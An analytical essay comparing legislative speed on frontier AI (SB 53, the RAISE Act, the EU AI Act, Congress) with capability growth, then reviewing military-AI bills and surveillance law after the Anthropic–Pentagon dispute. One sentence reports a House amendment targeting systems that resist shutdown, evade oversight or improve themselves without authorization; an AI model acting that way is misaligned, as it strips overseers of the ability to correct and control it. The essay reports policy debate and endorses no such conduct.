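| **Regulators can fine frontier developers** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |
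| **Months from introduction to final vote** | 8.2 | 3.3 | 37.0 |
| **Months from final vote to signature** | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| **Months from signature to possible fines** | 3.1 | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| **Total months** | 11.8 | 21.9 | 63.4 |

The count stops on the day regulators can first impose a fine. The date of the first actual fine would be a worse measure of legislative speed, because it also depends on when somebody breaks the law and gets caught.

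California was the fastest overall. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records every step of the bill, which spent much of its time waiting. The Senate's appropriations committee kept it for a month in the "suspense file", where it holds bills that would cost the state money. As the session neared its end in September, lawmakers suspended three procedural rules in eight days to pass the bill. They also worked on its main provision, the duty to publish a safety framework, for less time than the table suggests, because Senator Scott Wiener added it only in July.

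Counting from January 2025 understates how long California took, though. Tech Policy Press traces SB 53 back to February 2024, when Wiener introduced a more sweeping bill, SB 1047. The legislature passed that bill in about seven months, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53 took effect about 23 months after Wiener introduced SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in only 99 days. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it 190 days later. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York's procedure gave her until the end of the year and let her negotiate changes as a condition of signing. She first proposed replacing the whole text with something close to California's law, and legislators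 negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The legislature still had to pass the agreed changes as a separate bill. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it on January 8, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to AI Law Wiki. New York revised its law in 78 days, nine months before the law was due to take effect.

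Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which takes effect the same day as New York's law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An early version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

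The EU took more than five years to get from proposing the AI Act to being able to fine developers of general-purpose models under it. The European Commission proposed the act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament voted to add some in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models until shortly before negotiators reached a deal that December. Bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, duties for developers of general-purpose models that August, and the Commission's power to fine those developers in August 2026.

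Some of the European delay came after the vote. In November 2025, before most of the act applied, the Commission proposed amending it to postpone the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready.

### How far the models moved

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress over time. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

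METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of the tasks they can do, had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days counting only models released since 2024. SB 53 took 359 days from introduction to enforceable law, long enough for 2.7 doublings at the slower rate or 4 at the faster one. If a model could do one-hour tasks when Wiener introduced the bill, its successor would be able to do tasks of nearly 7 hours at the slower rate, or about 16 hours at the faster one, when the law took effect.

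Actual models provide a rough check on this. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 seven weeks after Wiener introduced SB 53, and Claude Opus 4.5 five weeks before the law took effect. METR put their horizons at 60 and 320 minutes, a fivefold increase in nine months. The estimates are imprecise (the plausible range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes), but the horizon clearly grew a great deal while California was making a law at a good pace for a legislature.

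For the RAISE Act's 667 days, the same calculation gives between 5 and 7.5 doublings. Starting from 60 minutes, the slower rate gives tasks of about 34 hours and the faster one about 180 hours. Nobody can properly check these figures with METR's tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the suite has too few tasks that the newest models fail. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also described capabilities as getting harder to measure, so lawmakers may soon have no good way to tell how far behind they are.

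Some doublings in task length are harder for AI models than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that a task gets steadily harder for a model each time its length doubles. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for a model, so the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, but not the progress during SB 53's passage, which was almost entirely on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

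A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. They are self-contained and have a clear test of success, and METR compares AI with people who are new to the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's figures with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those observed inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

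If Naam is right, a legislature has more time than the benchmark suggests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 15 to 22 months at METR's growth rates. Real work would reach each level that long after the benchmark, which is roughly the life of one state bill. Naam also argues that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If so, the delay is longer and increasing. But he compares company data with extrapolations, not with METR's direct measurements, and five months is a short period to estimate a trend from.

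### Whether progress is speeding up

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before rests on a different measure. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed some 15 employees and looked at internal data. They compared recent progress on well-specified tasks with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the calculation, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

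METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the second explanation is right, 1.4 would be less informative about Anthropic's true progress. But legislatures regulate the whole industry, so 1.4 is arguably the better guide for them.

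If the rate of AI progress has doubled, AI now advances as much during the year it takes to pass a bill as it used to in two years. At 1.4 times the old rate, it advances as much in that year as it used to in about 17 months. Legislatures would have to pass bills faster to avoid falling further behind than they were in 2025. This estimate does not justify halving METR's doubling times, because the index and the time horizon have different scales, and faster growth in one does not translate directly into faster doubling of the other.

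The cause of the acceleration matters more for the future than its exact size. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research, and it is confident that Anthropic did not simply increase its computing power faster than before. Such acceleration could continue, because each model may help build a better one. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Legislatures are not speeding up in a comparable way. A model can help legislative staff draft a bill in an afternoon, but committees and party leaders still have to agree to it.

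Some independent evidence supports an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress clearly sped up on several measures, beginning around the release of reasoning models in 2024. It warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Many of the uses that worry lawmakers involve such tasks. For example, no benchmark measures how well a model judges whether a building is a military target, and a commander may not learn the right answer until after the strike.

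### Laws that keep and laws that spoil

A count of doublings measures how much the models changed but not how much of the law became obsolete. Suppose California had required state approval for any model that could do four-hour tasks. That threshold would have looked distant in January 2025. But Opus 4.5 had a horizon of more than five hours, so developers would have passed the threshold before the law took effect, and officials would have begun with a model already in use.

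SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Those duties applied to Opus 4.5 in the same way as to the models of a year earlier. Developers must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models. This provision has become more useful with time, because internal use was a fairly obscure concern when Wiener introduced the bill and is now the main way AI speeds up AI research.

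Transparency laws can still go out of date in less visible ways. A developer can comply with a duty to publish a framework even if the framework doesn't suit its newest model, and the definition of a covered model can become too broad or too narrow. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update the bill's definition, but lawmakers dropped that power from the final version. EU law lets the Commission adjust the threshold of training computation above which a model's developer has extra duties.

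The long preparation periods in the table also do more harm with some laws than with others. If companies have a year to prepare for a reporting duty, the public gets its reports a year late. But while companies prepare for a limit on a dangerous capability, somebody may build and release it, and the release cannot be undone once the limit takes effect.

### Why Congress is slower

Congress has passed nothing comparable to SB 53. Under congressional procedure, many people can block a bill, but hardly anyone can force one through.

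A bill on AI first goes to one or more committees, and several may have jurisdiction because AI affects commerce, science, the courts and the armed forces. Each committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings and whether to let members amend the bill and vote on it, and most bills never reach a committee vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders then decide whether the bill reaches the floor. In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate, and ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so most laws need support from both. The two chambers must pass identical text, and the president can veto the bill.

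Some of this slowness is intentional. In *Law at the speed of innovation*, Dominguez Braswell (2025), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, describes American courts and legislatures as "contemplative, cautious, and process driven" by design. She suggests a specialist tribunal that could resolve AI disputes faster, perhaps with the consent of both parties or by answering technical questions for ordinary courts. Such a tribunal could apply law to new facts more quickly, but it would help less where there is no law to apply, as with the military's use of purchased data.

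Elections also limit how long Congress has to pass a bill. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when a Congress ends, in early January of each odd-numbered year, and its sponsors have to start again. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act in July 2026, so they had less than six months to get it through both chambers. Members spent much of that time campaigning. CBS News reported that the House had left for recess until after the November midterms with AI regulation "still stalled". A party that expects to gain seats also has a reason to wait for a better deal. The Democrats, for example, can write their own bill once they take over both chambers in January.

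### The fight over state laws

Congress has spent much of its effort on whether to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, but New York Governor Kathy Hochul still signed the RAISE Act a week later, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can direct federal agencies to oppose state laws and federal lawyers to challenge them, but it cannot repeal them.

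The House draft of June 2026 and the bill that Anthropic circulated that autumn reopened the question. By early December, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI or overridden the state laws, so those laws remained in force.

The dispute over whether a federal law should override state AI laws probably makes one harder to pass. Companies and many Republicans want a single national rulebook, and for some of them that is the main reason to have a federal law. Many Democrats will give up state laws only for federal rules that are at least as strong. As a result, members who could agree on a modest reporting duty end up arguing about whether it justifies overriding SB 53. A bill that left state laws alone might avoid this dispute, but it would lose some of the industry support that makes a bill attractive to Republicans.

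### When lawmakers have been quick

Congress can pass a law in days when it wants to. Representative James Sensenbrenner introduced the USA PATRIOT Act on October 23, 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The House passed it the next day, the Senate passed it the day after by 98 votes to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it on October 26. Most members had little time to read it. The government later used one of the law's provisions to collect the telephone records of millions of Americans, and Congress did not end that program until June 2015, more than thirteen years after the law passed.

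Congress passed a technology law almost as quickly in 2024. House members introduced a bill on March 5 to make the Chinese company ByteDance sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, and President Joe Biden signed a version of it on April 24 as part of a foreign aid package. That took 50 days, one day longer than the time between Hegseth's January memorandum and Trump's ban on Claude. Congress was also divided at the time, with a Republican House and a Democratic Senate. But Trump repeatedly postponed the law's enforcement after he returned to office in 2025.

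Congress has also passed a law on a harmful use of AI less than a year after the bill was first introduced. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act on June 18, 2024. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and the senators reintroduced it in January 2025. The House approved it in April by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19.

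These laws had to get past the same committees and Senate rules as any other. Members can waive most of the slow steps by agreement, and they did so because nearly all of them wanted the laws passed. The harms were also easy to understand. A voter does not need to know how an image generator works to see what is wrong with a fake nude picture of a schoolgirl. It is much harder to explain why a model that makes AI researchers more productive might be dangerous, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

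### Slowness or disagreement

The state timelines suggest that disagreement causes more of the delay than hearings and votes do. Of the 667 days the RAISE Act took to come into effect, New York's legislature used 99 and the governor's negotiations used 190. The other 378 were lead time between her signature and the effective date, during which the legislature also passed the agreed amendments. In California, the legislature passed a stricter bill in seven months in 2024, but the governor's veto added about a year.

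Sarah Binder (1999), in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock*, used newspaper editorials to list the important issues facing each Congress from 1947 to 1996, then counted how many ended without a law. Deadlock was more common when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate wanted different things. The basic procedure of introducing, debating and voting on a bill changed much less over that period, so it cannot easily explain why some Congresses achieved so much more than others. Her study measured whether Congress acted, not how quickly, and it ended long before AI became a political issue. But the contrast between the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the stalled bills on frontier AI fits her findings well.

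The two causes are partly connected. Lawmakers disagree about AI partly because it changes so fast that last year's evidence may no longer apply, and experts who study the same models reach different conclusions about their risks. If AI changed more slowly, there would be time to settle some of the facts. The 60-vote practice also allows moderate disagreement to block a bill entirely. Under simple majority rule, the Senate could pass bills that a large minority opposed, though the next majority could repeal them as easily.

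Disagreement best explains why there is no federal law on frontier AI, but it explains only part of the gap between legislatures and AI. Even a legislature that agreed would usually need most of a year to pass an ordinary bill. California's legislature took that long, and in that time the tasks models could complete grew from one hour to five hours in length. To keep up with the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Congress would have had to move about as fast as it did on the TikTok law, with members wanting the same outcome from the start.

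An agency can change rules faster than Congress can, but a majority in Congress must first agree to give it that power. If Congress remains as divided on AI as it was in 2026, faster procedures would do little to break the deadlock.

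## What Congress has proposed for military AI

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon came at a fairly convenient time for Congress, because the two contested uses were public by the end of February, months before the armed services committees had to finish their drafts of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that Congress has passed most of its AI legislation since late 2022 through that yearly act. If Congress was going to respond to the dispute within a year, it would most likely do so there.

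### Six bills in the Senate

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act on March 17, 18 days after Trump banned Claude. The bill would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The bans on surveillance and autonomous killing largely overlap with the two limits that Anthropic had refused to drop.

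The Secretary of Defense could waive the ban on autonomous killing, but would have to do so in writing and could not delegate the decision, according to congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares all six Senate bills, adds that a waiver would require "extraordinary circumstances" and evidence that the weapon makes errors no more often than trained people doing similar work.

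Some systems would clearly fail that test. In early trials, the department's main AI targeting software, Maven, correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In snowfall, Maven's accuracy dropped to 30%. A better version might pass in a desert and fail in a snowstorm, so the result would depend heavily on the conditions the department chooses for the comparison.

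The test also does not account for scale. Just Security cites reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times as many as it could process before Maven. If people and software both get 5% of targets wrong, the software would pass the test, even if using it raised the number of targets from 100 a day to 1,000 and the number of mistakes from five to 50.

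Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on defense spending and on the Armed Services Committee, relied more on certification. Their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or RAIDA Act, would require the under secretary for research and engineering to verify an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. The under secretary is Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic. He would check, among other things, that lawyers had reviewed the weapon and that it would stay within the time and area its operator intended, or stop or ask for instructions if it could not.

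A verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their release, so the department would have a strong reason to call most new versions substantially similar.

The RAIDA Act exempts ten categories of system from these reviews. Most are unsurprising, such as supervised weapons that intercept incoming attacks. But the Secretary could also exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, if he found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. He would have to notify the congressional defense committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. This would give Congress an unusually direct say over a single weapon, but that power would probably be vulnerable in court. After *INS v. Chadha*, a court might well strike down a veto by one committee, and the Secretary could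 then argue that notice alone was enough.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would leave decisions about the use of force to the people who use the weapon. It would require the department to design and employ its systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", and to keep records of targeting decisions.

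Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), short for Human Authority in Lethal Operations, would make a designated commander answerable under military and international law for each engagement or class of engagements. This gives the commander a good reason to refuse a weapon that seems unreliable. But if the class is every strike in a month-long campaign, the commander will know little about most of them. The bill also covers weapons whose AI only recommends or ranks targets, and it would require tests with a realistic number of civilians present.

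Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) focuses on oversight. It would require audit records for high-consequence systems, monitoring after deployment, and further human review when a system's output is uncertain or anomalous. The department would report to Congress, but could delay doing so if immediate disclosure might endanger national security.

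The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act, from Kelly and Tom Cotton, is the only one of the six bills with a Republican sponsor. It would order the department to find out where AI improves operators' performance and where it makes them worse at their jobs. It would not restrict any use of AI, but it would help establish whether operators will keep the skill to catch the machine's mistakes, which the other bills mostly depend on.

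| **Bill** | **Main requirement** | **Who would have the final say on a contested use** |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Guardrails Act** (Slotkin) | Bans on three uses | Congress on nuclear launch and surveillance; the Secretary of Defense on lethal autonomy, through the waiver |
| **RAIDA Act** (Coons and Reed) | Verification before development and before fielding, plus bans on similar uses | The under secretary for research and engineering; the Secretary on special exemptions, unless a committee objects |
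| **HALO Act** (Schiff) | A clear chain of command and realistic testing | The designated commander |
| **Secure and Accountable Military AI Act** (Gillibrand) | Audits, monitoring and reports | Department officials, with Congress informed, sometimes late |
| **Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act** (Kelly) | Weapons that people can understand, supervise and stop | The commander or operator |
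| **WARP Act** (Kelly and Cotton) | A study of AI's effects on operators | The department, as now |

None of the sponsors would give the developer a say, and on that they agree with Hegseth. Apart from the outright bans, their bills would leave the hard cases to an official in his department. They mainly change which official decides and what that official has to show first.

### What the Senate committee approved

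The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense act on June 10, 103 days after the ban on Claude and two days after Coons and Reed introduced their bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft largely follows the RAIDA Act and adds substantial parts of Kelly's bill. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the base text.

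Republicans may have found this easier because the RAIDA Act begins by making it department policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Human control also had support in the administration. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reminded both armed services committees that Vice President JD Vance had called for keeping life-and-death decisions in human hands.

Most of the new rules are in Section 1647, which would require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility." The section defines this as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force, ensure compliance with the law, and understand the situation in which the weapon is operating. Each system would need a fail-safe for manual control and would have to keep the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would record failures and near misses in a central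 repository. Section 1653 would require the Secretary to write regulations that keep an accountable human chain of command over every weapon.

The committee also adopted bans on the three uses in Slotkin's bill but left out her waiver. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) connects these bans to the dispute over Claude. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well as nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association adds that its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills.

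These rules would need people to enforce them. The committee assigned much of the testing to the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose budget the department had asked to cut by two thirds. Congress can put pressure on officials who ignore it by restricting their travel. Two sections of the committee's bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), limit the travel money of the under secretary for research and engineering, whose office would also verify the weapons. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) explains that the Senate's bill restricts several officials' travel until they meet objectives Congress has set.

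### The House version and the agreed text

The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Its AI provisions would require the department to write policy but mostly let it decide the content. Section 1524, from Representative Sara Jacobs, would require the department to update Directive 3000.09 to address human responsibility, testing, records and intervention. Another of her provisions would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. None of the House provisions that Just Security describes bans a particular use.

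One strength of Section 1524 is that the new policy would have to cover software for operational planning, target development and engagement recommendations, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. Directive 3000.09 concentrates on the weapon and its operator, but a chatbot that helps an analyst draw up a list of targets is not a weapon. The military reportedly already uses commercial models for such work. In June the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated under oath that a government version of Grok had contributed to Maven workflows that helped strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours.

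The House also wanted to speed up adoption. A House Armed Services Committee list of provisions includes a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models, directly before the update to the autonomy policy.

A few members wanted to go well beyond the February dispute. An amendment by Representative Valerie Foushee, posted in June (U.S. House, 2026), singles out systems that resist shutdown, evade oversight or substantially improve their own capabilities without human authorization. That focus is much closer to concerns about artificial general intelligence than anything in the six Senate bills, which treat AI mainly as a component of weapons and targeting.

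The full Senate appears to have been slower than the House. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. Leaders of both chambers then had to agree on a single text.

The U.S. House's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated December 8. The bill did not yet have a number, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Its nine divisions include a water projects act and the Fix Our Forests Act.

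In the titles on procurement and research, the negotiators treated AI and autonomy mainly as things to build and protect. They included autonomy requirements for unmanned ships, a plan for drone-centered reconnaissance units, standards for autonomous defenses against small drones, and a pilot program on securing the data AI systems use. They dropped the two limits on the under secretary's travel money from the research title, where the Senate committee had put them.

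It is unconfirmed whether the Senate's Section 1647 or the House's Section 1524 survived the negotiations. Just Security predicted in July that some provisions on human judgment, training, monitoring or accountability were highly likely to become law. The bans were much less certain, because both chambers wanted some policy but only the Senate committee's draft prohibited the contested uses.

Congress moved fairly quickly for a subject on which it had done little. The agreed text came 284 days after Trump's ban, and Congress usually passes the defense act in December or January, so a law could arrive within a year of the dispute. The yearly defense bill accounts for much of this speed, because nobody had to persuade congressional leaders to find time for a separate vote.

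### Defining human control

Nearly all the sponsors rely on human control as the main safeguard. Just Security's most important criticism is that none of them fully defines it. Directive 3000.09 already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Repeating the phrase in a statute would make the requirement harder for the Defense Department to repeal without making it easier to apply.

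The RAIDA Act does not fill this gap. It says that appropriate human judgment consists of two levels, but it defines them by how dangerous the weapon is and never says what the human must do at either level. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate or high risk.

According to Just Security, Kelly comes closest to a definition because he lists what the commander or operator must be able to do. The committee took the same approach in Section 1647. A list is more useful than the phrase alone because an inspector can check whether a weapon has a working stop button and whether the operator has been trained.

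It can also allow weapons that many people would call uncontrolled. Suppose one operator watches 20 drones that choose and attack vehicles on their own inside a marked area, and can recall any of them. The operator knows the mission, can supervise the drones and can stop them, so the system arguably meets Section 1647. But if each drone attacks ten seconds after choosing a target, the operator won't have time to judge most of the attacks. Anthropic's contract would have barred the department from using Claude to run these drones, because no person decides on each attack.

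Just Security asks how much time, information and independence an operator needs, but the bills don't specify this. If one officer had reviewed all 2,000 targets cited in the Grok declaration without sleep, each would have received just under three minutes. The military presumably divided the work among many people, so the actual reviews may have been longer. But the Senate committee's draft, as Just Security and the Arms Control Association describe it, sets no minimum review time.

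A longer review might not help much if the reviewer trusts the software too readily. Just Security cites reporting on Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, whose operators often treated its recommendations as if a person had made the decision. People also make serious mistakes without AI. Reporting indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Nobody has publicly attributed that strike to an AI error, and the Pentagon has not published a completed investigation.

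Lawmakers have a decent reason for leaving the definition loose. Requiring a person to approve every attack would outlaw defenses that have to fire within seconds, unless Congress exempted them. Each exemption would need its own definition, and the RAIDA Act already has ten definitions. The department would add that commanders understand a particular operation better than a legislator writing in advance. Under most of these bills, Hegseth would have a large part in deciding what counts as a human decision, so he could still say, as he told the Senate in April, that the department follows the law.

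I think Congress should define human control partly by its results. The department could slip false targets into an exercise and count how many the operators reject. If they approve nearly all of them, the human review isn't working, however good the interface is. Slotkin's bill already includes a comparison of the error rates of people and machines, and the WARP Act would provide for a study of how people perform alongside AI. A test that combined the two would be easier to enforce than the word "appropriate", and it would stay relevant as the models changed.

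### What would have been different in February

If Section 1647 had been law when Hegseth demanded "all lawful uses", the phrase would have covered somewhat less. Any use of Claude to launch a nuclear weapon would have been illegal, as would a lethal weapon with no human judgment at all.

That would have narrowed the disagreement over weapons without ending it. Hegseth could still have asked for Claude to run the 20 drones, and Amodei could still have answered that the model was not reliable enough. The main change is that Congress would have considered the question. Amodei had said he would keep his exceptions until Congress acted, so he would have had to decide whether a law permitting some autonomous attacks counted.

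The RAIDA Act's surveillance ban would have restricted less than it appears to. It forbids the department to use AI to monitor or profile people in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used". That phrase seems meant to cover the purchased location records that worried Amodei. But the same sentence exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law", and Amodei had complained that analysing purchased records in bulk is already legal. A department lawyer could therefore argue that the exception allows it, in which case the ban would forbid only what was already illegal.

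The exception could also be read more narrowly, as protecting only programs that a statute specifically authorizes, such as foreign intelligence collection under Section 702. A court might prefer this reading, because under the broad one the ban would prohibit almost nothing, but a court could rule on the question only if somebody brought a case. Congress could remove most of the doubt by saying whether the department may run purchased data through a model without a warrant.

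The House's approach would have changed even less by February. Section 1524 would have required the department to revise its own directive, so Hegseth's officials would have written the new policy. It might still have been a good one, particularly for software that recommends targets.

Congress has paid the least attention to what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, the part of the dispute that did Anthropic the most damage. Just Security finds that the six bills agree on five kinds of safeguard: human judgment, competent operators, testing, monitoring and prohibitions. None of these concerns the treatment of suppliers. The RAIDA Act does not mention usage policies or supply chain risk designations. Under a law like it, Hegseth could still have demanded that Anthropic allow every use that remained lawful, set the same deadline and threatened the same penalties.

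## What "any lawful use" leaves open

A contract that allows any lawful use protects people only as far as the law does, and the two sides disagree about how far that is. Parnell, the department's spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal anyway. Amodei thought the law permitted a lot of it. They may have been talking about different things. It is usually illegal for an agency to tap Americans' phones without a court order, but it may be legal to buy records of where those phones have been and give them to a model.

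### What surveillance law covers

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so officials usually need a judge's warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover some records people share with a company, such as bank records and lists of dialed phone numbers. This exception became far more important once people carried phones that constantly report their location. The Court limited it in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for seven days of location records from a phone company.

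The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* on June 29, 2026, four months after Trump's ban on Claude. Police looking for a bank robber had used a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to find the phones near a given place at a given time. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a 6–3 majority that people do not make their data freely available to the government "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The police had obtained only about two hours of location history, but according to *Every Phone Leaves a Trail*, by the law firm Wiley, the Court refused to allow even a short "grace period" without a warrant.

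Congress has added two main statutes. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain records from phone, email and cloud companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs electronic spying inside the United States. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, the government must generally show a special court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, relaxed this requirement for foreigners abroad. Under it, the court approves procedures, and the agencies then choose the individual targets.

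Neither statute was written with data brokers in mind. This was the main argument of the brief that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) filed in support of Anthropic in March, with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They point out that the 1986 act restricts communications companies but not the brokers who collect data from apps and sell it. FISA does not expressly mention purchases, and the Department of Defense maintains that the law doesn't cover them.

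The remaining limits are the executive branch's own rules. A 2016 department manual lets its intelligence units deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a department function requires it. The manual's definition of "publicly available" includes anything the public can buy. A 2024 framework directs the intelligence agencies to limit their collection of sensitive personal data "to the maximum extent feasible", as far as their mission allows.

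### Profiles of a million residents

Suppose a defense intelligence agency buys a year of phone location records on a million residents of an American city and has a model write a profile of each person.

Companies collect the records before the agency gets involved, and AI changes little at this stage. A weather app, for example, asks for a user's location, and code inside the app passes the coordinates to a broker. One broker, X-Mode, sold military customers data from apps including a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app. Federal law places few limits on this trade. A 2024 act forbids brokers to sell Americans' sensitive data to China and a few other adversaries, but Congress has not passed a similar ban on sales to the Pentagon.

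The agency then buys the records from a broker. It would have needed a court's permission to demand the same information from a phone company, but the 2016 manual allows the purchase if officials think it necessary. They may not even have to meet that test. The ACLU and CDT suspect that the department does not count buying a worldwide dataset as "intentional" collection on Americans, even when everyone knows that Americans are in it. AI makes the records more useful, though not cheaper, so the agency has a reason to buy data on a whole city when it might once have bought data on one neighborhood.

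Next, the agency needs names, because the records usually identify phones only by a number. That number does little to hide who owns the phone. If a phone is at one address at night and another on weekdays, property and employment records can probably identify its owner. An analyst could always do this for one phone, and a model can do it for every phone in the records.

No statute specifically regulates this matching. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps American location data in a separate database and requires internal approval for each query. In January 2021 the *New York Times* reported that the agency had given approval five times in two and a half years. But the rule does not limit how many people a query can affect, so a single approval to run a model over the whole database could cover a million residents.

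The model can now add web browsing records and social media posts, and list where each person worships, which clinics they visit and whom they meet. The Fourth Amendment mainly restricts how the government gets information, so a court would not ordinarily treat the government's analysis of records it already holds as a second search.

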